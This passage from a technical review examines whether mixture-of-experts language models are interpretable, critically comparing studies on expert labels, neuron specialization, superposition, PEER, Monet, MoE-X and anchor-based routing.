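Labels based on peaks have a reasonable defence. The router must always choose k experts, even when fewer than k have anything useful to add, so some selections may only fill the quota. This would fit Engmann and colleagues' finding that OLMoE often tolerates the loss of most of a token's active experts. A label that ignored those selections would predict routing poorly but could still describe the expert's work well.

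But small contributions can't all be dismissed as filler, because they may add up, as in the patent example. Testing this would require removing the expert only where its contribution is small and measuring the damage over many tokens, which neither study did. Herbst and colleagues claim only that experts are coherent enough for a short label to be useful, and they accept that some superposition probably remains.

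#### How much of the gap comes from the test?

*RouterInterp* points out that the scores are not comparable. On the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used, accepting everything would score 0.67 instead of 0.26.

The proportions can even change which description looks better. With the researchers' general prompt, descriptions written from the passages with the highest router weights had an average precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81. They therefore accepted about 12 of the 15 correct passages and 28 of the 85 wrong ones. RouterInterp's descriptions accepted about 10 and 11. If both kept the same error rates on a test with ten passages of each kind, the scores would be roughly:

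| Description | Correct passages accepted | Wrong passages accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the highest router weights | 8.1 of 10 | 3.3 of 10 | 0.76 |
| RouterInterp | 6.4 of 10 | 1.3 of 10 | 0.72 |

The broader descriptions would do slightly better. This conversion is rough because it uses averages over experts. The 15% test is closer to real routing, since each expert in these models receives 12.5% of tokens on average, but RouterInterp's advantage depends partly on the choice of 15%.

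The judge's instructions also put short labels at a disadvantage. The judge must treat an overlap in broad domain as a failure and require the highlighted token to match a specific pattern in context. A label of 3 to 12 words has little room for such patterns, while a RouterInterp description can list any number of them. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of words.

Length doesn't explain the whole gap. The descriptions written from passages with the highest router weights could also be long and list several patterns, and they scored 0.42 against RouterInterp's 0.49. But these passages are also peaks, measured by router weight instead of contribution. The missing comparison is a description written from a random sample of the tokens the expert receives. If such a description did as well as RouterInterp, the improvement would come from looking beyond the peaks, and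 the autoencoder features would be unnecessary.

### Different neurons for different domains

An expert with several jobs might use different neurons for each. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* provides evidence on this from six models. Written as a formula, its importance score for neuron i in expert e on text from domain d is

I = √( Σ [p(t) a(t)]² ) × ‖w‖

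where the sum runs over all tokens t in the text, p(t) is the expert's router weight, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. The score includes every token the expert receives, but squaring gives more weight to large contributions. One token with a contribution of 10 counts as much as 100 tokens with a contribution of 1, so the score falls somewhere between a measure of peaks and a measure of all selections.

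The highest-scoring neurons overlap far more between two samples from the same domain than between samples from different domains. A domain's important neurons are also concentrated in certain experts, with the top tenth of experts containing 42% to 74% of them on average, depending on the model.

#### Enriched experts

These could simply be experts that matter for every domain. To rule this out, the researchers considered only neurons that are in the top set for exactly one domain, and computed an enrichment ratio for each expert and domain:

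F = (share of the expert's exclusive neurons that belong to the domain) / (share of the layer's exclusive neurons that belong to the domain)

For example, if 60 of an expert's 200 exclusive neurons are for medicine, and medicine accounts for 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons, F is 0.30/0.10 = 3. The expert has three times the expected share of medical neurons, but 70% of its exclusive neurons still belong to other domains. The researchers call an expert enriched for a domain if F is above 1 and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

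The router selects experts enriched for a domain, such as medicine, more often on text from that domain, but it also selects them regularly on other text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 16% of experts are enriched for any given domain. They receive 40% of the router's selections on new text from that domain and 14% on text from the others, so outside their domain they are selected nearly as often as the average expert.

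The study has nine domains, so the 16% figure means that an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is enriched for about 1.5 of them (9 × 0.16). Across the six models, the average ranges from 1.2 to 2.1 domains.

The nine domains cover five kinds of content, four of which appear both as multiple-choice questions and as text for free generation. An expert enriched for two domains could specialize in medicine in both formats, which would fit the domain specialization hypothesis, or in medicine and code, which would fit the hypothesis that one expert holds several unrelated jobs. The study doesn't report which combinations occur. Treating the formats as separate domains also excludes some of the best candidates for medical neurons, because a neuron that is important in both formats isn't exclusive to either.

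#### Do domains use different parts of the same expert?

Routing alone could cause the low overlap between domains if each domain used its own experts. The study therefore calculates how high the overlap would be if the neurons in each expert had the same importance ranking for every domain. If one domain had 100 important neurons in an expert and another had 60, they would share 60. The sum over all experts is the largest overlap possible given how each domain's important neurons are distributed across experts.

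| Model | Largest possible overlap between domains | Actual overlap between domains | Actual overlap within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 39.9% | 23.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.9% | 16.3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 48.5% | 15.2% | 57.8% |

In all six models, the overlap between domains is well below the limit. Random differences between text samples would lower the overlap somewhat, but they can't explain the whole gap, because two samples from the same domain overlap far more. Domains therefore rely on partly different neurons inside the experts they share. The earlier comparison of shared tokens showed that this is true even for the same words.

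This is the best evidence so far that one expert can do different things on different kinds of text, but it doesn't show that the jobs are unrelated. An expert that only closes brackets would show the same pattern if it used some neurons for brackets in code and others for brackets in medical citations.

#### Removing a domain's neurons

The study also tests whether the models depend on these neurons. Removing the top 10% for code reduced accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to zero in all six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had scored 87%. Removing the top neurons for mathematics had a similar effect on mathematics tests. When the researchers removed 10% of neurons at random instead, no model lost more than 16 percentage points on any of the nine tests.

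The neurons are necessary for these tasks, but they may not be specific to them. The sets include neurons that are important for several domains, and the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain. A model without its code neurons might also have failed at mathematics or writing ordinary sentences. Testing every damaged model on every task would show how separate the jobs are.

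### An experiment on one model

The studies disagree partly because they use different models, passages and scoring rules. OLMoE would be a good model for a direct test because some of its layers, including the last, already have both one-sentence labels and autoencoders. The test could have four steps.

1. For each expert, draw a random sample of the tokens it receives and sort them into groups by the size of its contribution. For comparison, add occurrences of the same vocabulary items that the router sends elsewhere.
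2. Write two descriptions of equal length from separate text, one with a single theme or operation and one that lists several. Score both in each group.
3. For each topic on the list, compare which neurons are active and which words the expert's output promotes.
4. Remove the expert on tokens from one topic at a time, and measure the damage to the model's predictions on that topic.

The possible results differ as follows.

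| If the expert has | Best description on random selections | Neurons and promoted words | Removing the expert hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | Single theme | Similar across its topics | Topics in that domain |
| One operation in many domains | Single operation | Promoted words play a similar role; neurons may differ | That operation in every domain |
| Several unrelated jobs | List | Different for each job | Each of the listed topics |
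| One main job and many unimportant selections | List | Large contributions only in the main job | Only the main job |

In the last case, the list would predict routing better even though the single theme described nearly all of the expert's useful work. Other experts can make up for a missing one, so the fourth step should remove the expert for many tokens at once and compare the effect with that of removing other experts selected for the same tokens.

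## Do many small experts make a model easier to interpret?

The claim that many small experts make a model easier to interpret combines three separate ideas. Small experts might be less redundant, so that each does something the others can't. Their neurons might each respond to a single concept. People might also be better able to understand the model, for example to predict its behaviour or find the cause of a mistake. A model could have one of these properties without the others, since every expert could be irreplaceable while doing a mix of unrelated things that nobody could describe.

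### Splitting experts to reduce redundancy

Dai and colleagues designed DeepSeekMoE to fix two weaknesses of models with few, large experts. If a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives many kinds of tokens and has to store very different knowledge in the same parameters. Several experts may also learn the same common knowledge, because processing their tokens requires it.

One design divides each expert's neurons among several smaller experts to separate different kinds of knowledge. To avoid duplicating knowledge, it also adds shared experts, which can hold what all tokens need, and the router picks correspondingly fewer of the others.

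They argue for splitting experts because it raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. In the model they tested, one of the 64 experts in each layer was shared, so the router picked 7 of the other 63, which still allows 553,270,671 combinations. The number of combinations measures how flexibly a layer can combine its experts, which matters for performance. But a router that chose at random would have just as many, so the number doesn't show what any one expert does.

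DeepSeekMoE, which combines many small experts with shared experts that are always active, performed better than GShard, an earlier design with 16 large experts. Dai and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models of both designs on 100 billion tokens, and the prediction error was 1.808 for DeepSeekMoE and 1.867 for GShard. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. Newer models have kept both ideas. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 have 256 routed experts and a shared one in each layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B combines 128 routed experts with a dense block that is always active.

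#### Removing the top experts

Dai and colleagues tested whether experts were redundant by switching off the ones the router ranked highest for each token, so that tokens went to lower-ranked experts instead. If other experts can do the same work, the prediction error should rise only a little. They compared DeepSeekMoE with the enlarged GShard model because both started with the same error. DeepSeekMoE's error rose faster, and they concluded that its experts are harder to replace.

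Another possible cause is the router's confidence. In DeepSeekMoE's formula, the weights of the selected experts don't have to add up to one. If the top experts have a total weight of 0.6 and their replacements only 0.1, the routed part of the layer's output could shrink to about a sixth, even if the replacements compute the same thing. A model with a more confident router would therefore look less redundant. Small experts are also not always hard to replace. Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE, which has 64 small experts per layer, can lose most of a token's active experts in many layers with little damage.

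The researchers also switched off the shared expert and activated one more routed expert in its place. The error rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so perplexity nearly doubled, from 6.1 to 11.2. The shared expert processes every token and is the least specialized expert in the layer, so this result shows that an expert can be hard to replace without being specialized.

### Less superposition in toy models

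There is a theoretical reason to expect cleaner neurons in mixture-of-experts models, with each neuron representing fewer concepts. A dense layer computes all its neurons for every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare concept would be wasted most of the time. Storing several rare concepts in the same neurons is more efficient, although the concepts interfere when they occur together. A mixture-of-experts layer can keep rarely needed neurons in an expert that usually stays off. Concepts stored in different experts also can't interfere within an expert.

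Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on very small networks. The input is a list of numbers, each of which stands for one feature and is often zero. The network has to compress the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Each expert has its own matrix W and computes

h = Wx, then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A router chooses which experts process each input. Since the researchers know the true features, they can see exactly how each expert stores them.

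Each feature corresponds to a direction in the expert's hidden space, given by a column of W. Two features interfere, and are said to be in superposition, when their directions are not at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" when an expert stores it with little interference, which is a weaker condition than the feature having its own neuron. For example, an expert with two neurons could store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, but both neurons respond to both features.

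#### More experts or sparser routing?

The main comparison used inputs with 100 features and four models with the same total size.

| Model | Hidden dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 100% |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. The paper emphasizes routing sparsity, but this comparison is better evidence about the effect of the number and size of experts, because the three mixture models activate nearly the same share of their experts.

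The way the researchers measured features per dimension may have exaggerated the trend. Their formula is

(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

where k is the number of active experts, m is the number of dimensions per expert, and ‖Wₑ‖² roughly counts the features that expert e stores. They describe pₑ both as the probability that the router uses the expert and as the expert's average router weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. But the weights add up to 1, and dividing them by k would make the result five times too low for the model with 20 experts and leave it unchanged for the model with four. If the researchers used the weights, the formula alone would produce a decline.

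The dense model rebuilt its input more accurately than any of the mixture models, because its greater superposition let it store more features. The gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept the size of each expert fixed and added more experts, with one active at a time. This made routing sparser, and superposition mostly fell. But the larger models also had more total capacity, which by itself reduces the need for superposition.

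#### What counts as a specialized expert

Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialized in a feature if the router sends it inputs in which only that feature is active and the expert stores the feature with little interference. They trained 100 models with ten experts each to see how often these two conditions occur together. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one, and 152 stored two or more. Experts that stored one feature cleanly received about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of those in which only that feature was active.

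So even in this simple setting, nearly half of the experts had no clean feature. Experts stored only important features cleanly. In one test where all features mattered equally, each expert stored all of its features in superposition.

The paper also describes a model that would avoid superposition completely. If at most three of 100 features are ever active together, the model could have an expert for every possible set of three, and the router would pick the matching one. This would take 161,700 experts. Each feature would belong to 4,851 of them, so no single expert would be responsible for it, and the model would be hard to summarize even though it was free of interference.

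### Probing neurons in large models

Herbst and colleagues tested whether real language models show the same effect. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements (such as loops and comments), and 10 simple text properties (such as whether a token contains a digit).

Their method is sparse probing, which measures how many neurons one needs to recognize a concept. For each concept, it works as follows:

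1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. Find the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognize the concept from the activations of only the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and test it on other tokens.

If the classifier can detect a concept from one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely. If it needs dozens, the network has spread the concept over many neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, the researchers probed each expert separately, using only the tokens the router sent to it. They reported the score of the best layer in each dense model and the best expert in each mixture model.

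The mixture models did better on nearly every concept, and the gap was largest when only a single neuron was used, which often gave a nearly perfect score. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total number of parameters and seven times as many active ones. Among the mixture models, scores tended to be higher where routing was sparser. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons cleaner, and that models will become easier to interpret as they become sparser.

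The comparison behind these results is unfair because three features of the method favour models with many small experts. The paper reports no control for any of them.

#### The best of thousands of experts

OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so its score is the best of 32. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so its score is the best of 6,144. With more candidates, it is more likely that one does well by luck.

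Small samples make the problem worse. The dense model's classifiers are tested on 1,250 tokens, a quarter of the 5,000. An average expert in Qwen3 receives only a sixteenth of the tokens, which leaves 78 for the test. Suppose every layer and every expert has a neuron that is right exactly 80% of the time, and chance affects each test independently. The last column of the table shows the best accuracy we would then expect to see.

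| Model | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Best accuracy by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Luck alone would put the mixture models ahead of the dense one and give sparser models higher scores, as in the actual results. The actual effect of luck is probably smaller, because test results for different experts aren't fully independent. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this effect, but the paper describes only one split, into training and test tokens.

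Some of the advantage could also come from OLMoE having more neurons. Its experts contain 1,048,576, about three times as many as the 352,256 in OLMo-7B's feed-forward blocks. A network with more neurons doesn't have to share them between concepts as much. Matching the total number of parameters doesn't control for this.

#### Tokens that the router has already sorted

The researchers balanced examples and non-examples before removing the tokens that the router sent elsewhere, and they don't mention rebalancing them afterwards. If the router sends mostly punctuation to an expert, nearly all of the remaining tokens will be examples of punctuation.

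This can inflate the F1 score they used. A classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 if half the tokens are examples of the concept, but 0.95 if 90% are. The best expert for a concept could therefore get a nearly perfect score without having any neuron that recognizes it. Adding more neurons would hardly improve that score, and a clean neuron would give the same result. A classifier that uses no neurons would show how much of the score comes from the router.

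If the router does sort tokens by concept, that is useful to know, but it is a fact about the router, not the neurons. Testing a neuron only on the tokens its expert receives also doesn't show how much of the concept the neuron covers. A neuron might recognize every verb its expert receives while most of the verbs in a text go to other experts, so someone who wanted to find all the verbs would need to know about those experts too.

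#### Number, size and sparsity change together

Even with perfect probes, the trend across models wouldn't show which property makes neurons cleaner. Mixtral has a few very large experts and activates a high proportion of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the opposite in all three respects. The models also differ in their training data and methods, and Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one another.

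Two pairs of models in the study could partly separate size from sparsity:

| Model | Neurons per expert | Share of experts active |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1,536 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 768 | 6.25% |

If small experts mattered in themselves, OLMoE should score higher than gpt-oss-20b, and Qwen3 higher than GLM. The two models in each pair should score about the same if only sparsity mattered. Herbst and colleagues group the models by sparsity and don't examine expert size separately. Even if they did, two pairs of models from different companies would be weak evidence.

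*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) varied the number of experts more directly, in image classifiers. The researchers disabled one expert at a time and recorded which classes of image the network then got wrong. Removing a perfectly monosemantic expert would destroy the network's accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged. On average, experts came closer to this in layers that had more of them. This is better evidence than the trend across language models, because it comes from an intervention and from models of the same design. But the test relies on an image classifier's fixed list of classes, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model.

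### A million experts with one neuron each

Experts can be split until each has only one neuron. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced a layer of such experts called PEER. It has 1,048,576 experts and activates 128 of them, or about 0.01%, for each token.

An ordinary router would have to compute more than a million scores per token. PEER instead divides the token's query vector into two halves and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 vectors. Every expert corresponds to one pair of vectors, one from each list, and its score is the sum of the pair's two scores:

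score of expert (i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The best 16 experts must come from the best 16 entries in each list, so the router only has to check 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. PEER does this eight times with different queries, which gives the 128 active experts.

He designed PEER for efficiency and measured only that. He replaced the middle feed-forward block of small language models with a PEER layer and compared it with other designs trained with the same amount of computation. At the larger of two budgets, perplexity on web text was 16.45 with PEER, 17.12 with 128 large experts and 18.31 for a dense model. Nearly all of the million experts were used. None of these results show whether a person could say what an expert does. Each expert has only one neuron, so whether the experts are interpretable depends on whether single neurons have clear meanings.

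#### Monet

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) used a similar number of experts, about 262,000 per layer, to make the model easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders decompose a model's activations into features, but they reproduce those activations imperfectly, so a model that runs on the reproduced activations performs worse. Monet builds the same kind of decomposition into the model from the start, so it doesn't need a second network to approximate the activations.

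Using many small experts is intended to make a model easier to control. According to an independent explanation of *Monet*, developers can remove the experts for Python, biology or toxic language to delete that capability and leave the rest of the model largely intact. Successful removal would show that a capability is concentrated in a group of experts, but not that each expert has one clear meaning, because the group could contain thousands of experts that nobody can describe individually.

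Very small experts also seem to have trouble with work that every token needs. *Research Log*, a set of notes on PEER and Monet, reports that neither handles attention sinks well. These are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean. Adding a small dense block to each layer fixed this well, but *Research Log* predicts that it would make the model somewhat less interpretable, because the block could take over work from the experts. Like DeepSeekMoE's shared expert, such a block is active on every token, so it's unlikely to have a simple description.

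### Sparse neurons may matter more than small experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues compared several of these designs on the same task in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025). They trained small models on records of chess games, where the state of the board is always known. They then found the neuron that best predicted each property of the board, such as which piece is on a certain square. "Coverage" is the average of these neurons' prediction scores. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can recover the whole board from the neurons.

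| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Standard mixture of 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 8 experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All the models predicted chess moves about equally well, but they differed in interpretability. PEER and Monet, which are designed for huge numbers of tiny experts, were less interpretable than the dense model, while an ordinary mixture with only eight large experts was more interpretable. This counts against the idea that interpretability simply improves as experts become smaller and more numerous.

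Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the shortcut PEER and Monet use to score their experts. PEER computes a million scores from only 2,048 numbers per query, so a token that raises one of these numbers raises the scores of 1,024 experts, whether or not they have anything in common. If they are right, many small experts might still make a model easier to interpret if the router could choose each expert independently. The researchers didn't test such a model.

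The standard mixture's lead over the dense model may partly reflect its larger number of neurons. Its best neuron for each property is chosen from 16,384 in the layer, four times the dense model's 4,096.

#### How MoE-X works

The researchers designed MoE-X around the fact that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are switched off. Multiplying each expert's neurons by its router weight and putting them all in one long list leaves the layer's output unchanged. On this view, having many neurons and using few at a time should make them easier to interpret, and dividing them into experts is just a way to do this with little compute.

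An ordinary expert is not sparse inside, because nearly all of its neurons are active to some degree whenever the router selects it. MoE-X therefore makes two changes:

- Its neurons use ReLU, so that many of them are completely inactive. In the chess model, this reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.
- Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate for a token and picks the experts with the fewest. It does this from the averages and variances of the expert's weights, so it doesn't need to run the expert first.

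The researchers tested the changes separately. ReLU alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while the new router alone raised it only to 0.740. Together they raised it to 0.840. Coverage hardly changed in any version. Most of the improvement therefore came from sparse neurons inside the experts rather than from choosing different experts. ReLU alone doesn't reliably help, though, since it lowered both of the dense model's scores in the main comparison.

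In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues also found that dense models became more interpretable as their hidden layers got wider. The widest model reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a narrower model with a sparse autoencoder and a similar total number of parameters. So widening a model can make it more interpretable even without experts, although in a dense model every extra neuron adds to the computation for each token.

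#### From chess to language

For text, the researchers trained a small and a medium version of MoE-X, with 180 and 555 million active parameters. On one collection of web text, the small version did modestly worse than a standard mixture, with a perplexity of 19.42 against 18.36, but better than the dense GPT-2 Small, which had 22.83. The medium version did slightly better than the standard mixture, with 14.78 against 15.43.

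They then had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and judge from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The neurons of the small MoE-X did about as well as autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small, and those of the medium version did better. The second comparison is uneven because the medium MoE-X is larger than GPT-2 Small. Heap and colleagues' results on random networks are also a reason to treat such scores with caution. But MoE-X has a practical advantage over an autoencoder because its neurons are part of the model, so describing them leaves out none of the computation.

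### A router that is easier to read

One could also make the router's choices easier to explain without changing the experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave each expert a learned vector called an anchor. The router scores an expert by the cosine similarity between its anchor and the hidden state, multiplied by a constant. One can explain why a token went to an expert by looking at how close the two vectors are.

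The difference from an ordinary router is smaller than it sounds. An ordinary score is also a comparison with a vector, namely the expert's row w in the router matrix:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x)

For any token, ‖x‖ is the same for all experts, so the two methods can rank the experts differently only because the rows of an ordinary router can have different lengths. Anyone can compute the same cosines for an ordinary router and multiply them by those lengths.

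Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the two routers in otherwise identical models, training each three times. The models had 295 million parameters and four layers of 256 experts, and were trained on a 103-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 without. With a different training schedule, the anchor router did slightly better, with 12.52 against 12.57. It needs about three times as much computation as the other router to calculate its scores, but this would be a negligible part of the total in a large model.

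The experts were no more specialized in meaning with anchors than without. Three language models rated nearly all the experts from one pair of models from 1 to 10 on how coherent their typical tokens were, without being told which router was used.

| Judge | With anchors | Ordinary router |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

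The differences are tiny and not statistically significant. The judges classified 44% to 54% of the experts as syntactic, for example specializing in punctuation or suffixes, and 18% to 37% as semantic. The mix was about the same for both routers. Anchors had small advantages on other measures. With anchors, for instance, each expert received a somewhat narrower range of tokens, and in the deeper layers the pieces of a word went to the same expert slightly more often.

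#### Doubling the number of experts

The same study contains one of the few controlled tests of whether individual experts are more coherent when a model has more of them. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained anchor models with 128 and 256 experts per layer. All experts were the same size, and every model ended training with four active experts per token, so doubling the number of experts also made routing twice as sparse. They measured coherence with two scores, internal cohesion and external purity, both based on how similar an expert's 20 most typical tokens are, as measured by a separate model.

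| Active experts during training | Number of experts | Perplexity | Internal cohesion | External purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 4 | 128 → 256 | 12.75 → 12.57 | 0.240 → 0.227 | 0.362 → 0.363 |
| 1, then 2, then 4 | 128 → 256 | 12.84 → 12.66 | 0.238 → 0.217 | 0.361 → 0.357 |
| 2, then 4 | 128 → 256 | 12.67 → 12.52 | 0.208 → 0.221 | 0.329 → 0.328 |

Using more experts improved the predictions every time but didn't consistently make the experts more coherent. The training schedule had a clearer effect on purity than the number of experts did. The evidence is modest because the coherence scores mostly come from a single training run per model. They may also measure the wrong thing, since internal cohesion had almost no correlation with the judges' ratings. Doubling the number of experts is also a small change compared with the difference between Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

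### From clean neurons to a model people can understand

Herbst and colleagues argue that if each of an expert's neurons responds to one concept, and the router sends the expert related inputs, then the expert as a whole should have one describable task. They take the higher label scores of sparser models as support for this.

The second condition matters most. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons. Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, those concepts could all be unrelated, and no single sentence would cover them. Only coherent routing prevents this, and the evidence from *RouterInterp* suggests that routers often send an expert several unrelated kinds of text.

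Ye and colleagues argue that single experts respond to unrelated things, but that the path a token takes through the experts in several layers has a clear meaning. Athmaram and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that paths group tokens by function, even when the language or wording differs. Two unrelated kinds of token might share an expert in one layer but go to different experts in the next, so the path identifies a token's function even when no single expert does.

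Splitting experts has a drawback if people should interpret paths rather than individual experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, which one could label one by one, but it has 128⁴⁸ possible paths (more than 10¹⁰⁰), even counting only the first-choice expert in each of its 48 layers. A model uses only a tiny fraction of these paths, and similar ones can form groups, but somebody still has to find and describe the groups. The large number of combinations that Dai and colleagues wanted for performance makes this harder.

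These studies measured how well a neuron predicts a concept, how well a label predicts where an expert is active, or how similar an expert's tokens are. None measured whether people understand a model better when it has many small experts. A more direct test would compare two equally capable models, one with a few large experts and one with many small ones. Two groups of people would each get descriptions of one model's parts, then predict how that model behaves on new text or which part to remove to fix a given mistake. Both groups would have to be given the same amount of time, because 6,144 labels, even if accurate, are of little use to someone who can't read them all.

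Developers can avoid having to work out what some experts do by choosing their purpose in advance. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* adds eight experts to every layer of an existing model and trains the model so that hazardous knowledge about biology or hacking moves into them. Developers can then delete these experts. They still have to work out what the original 128 or 256 experts in each layer do.
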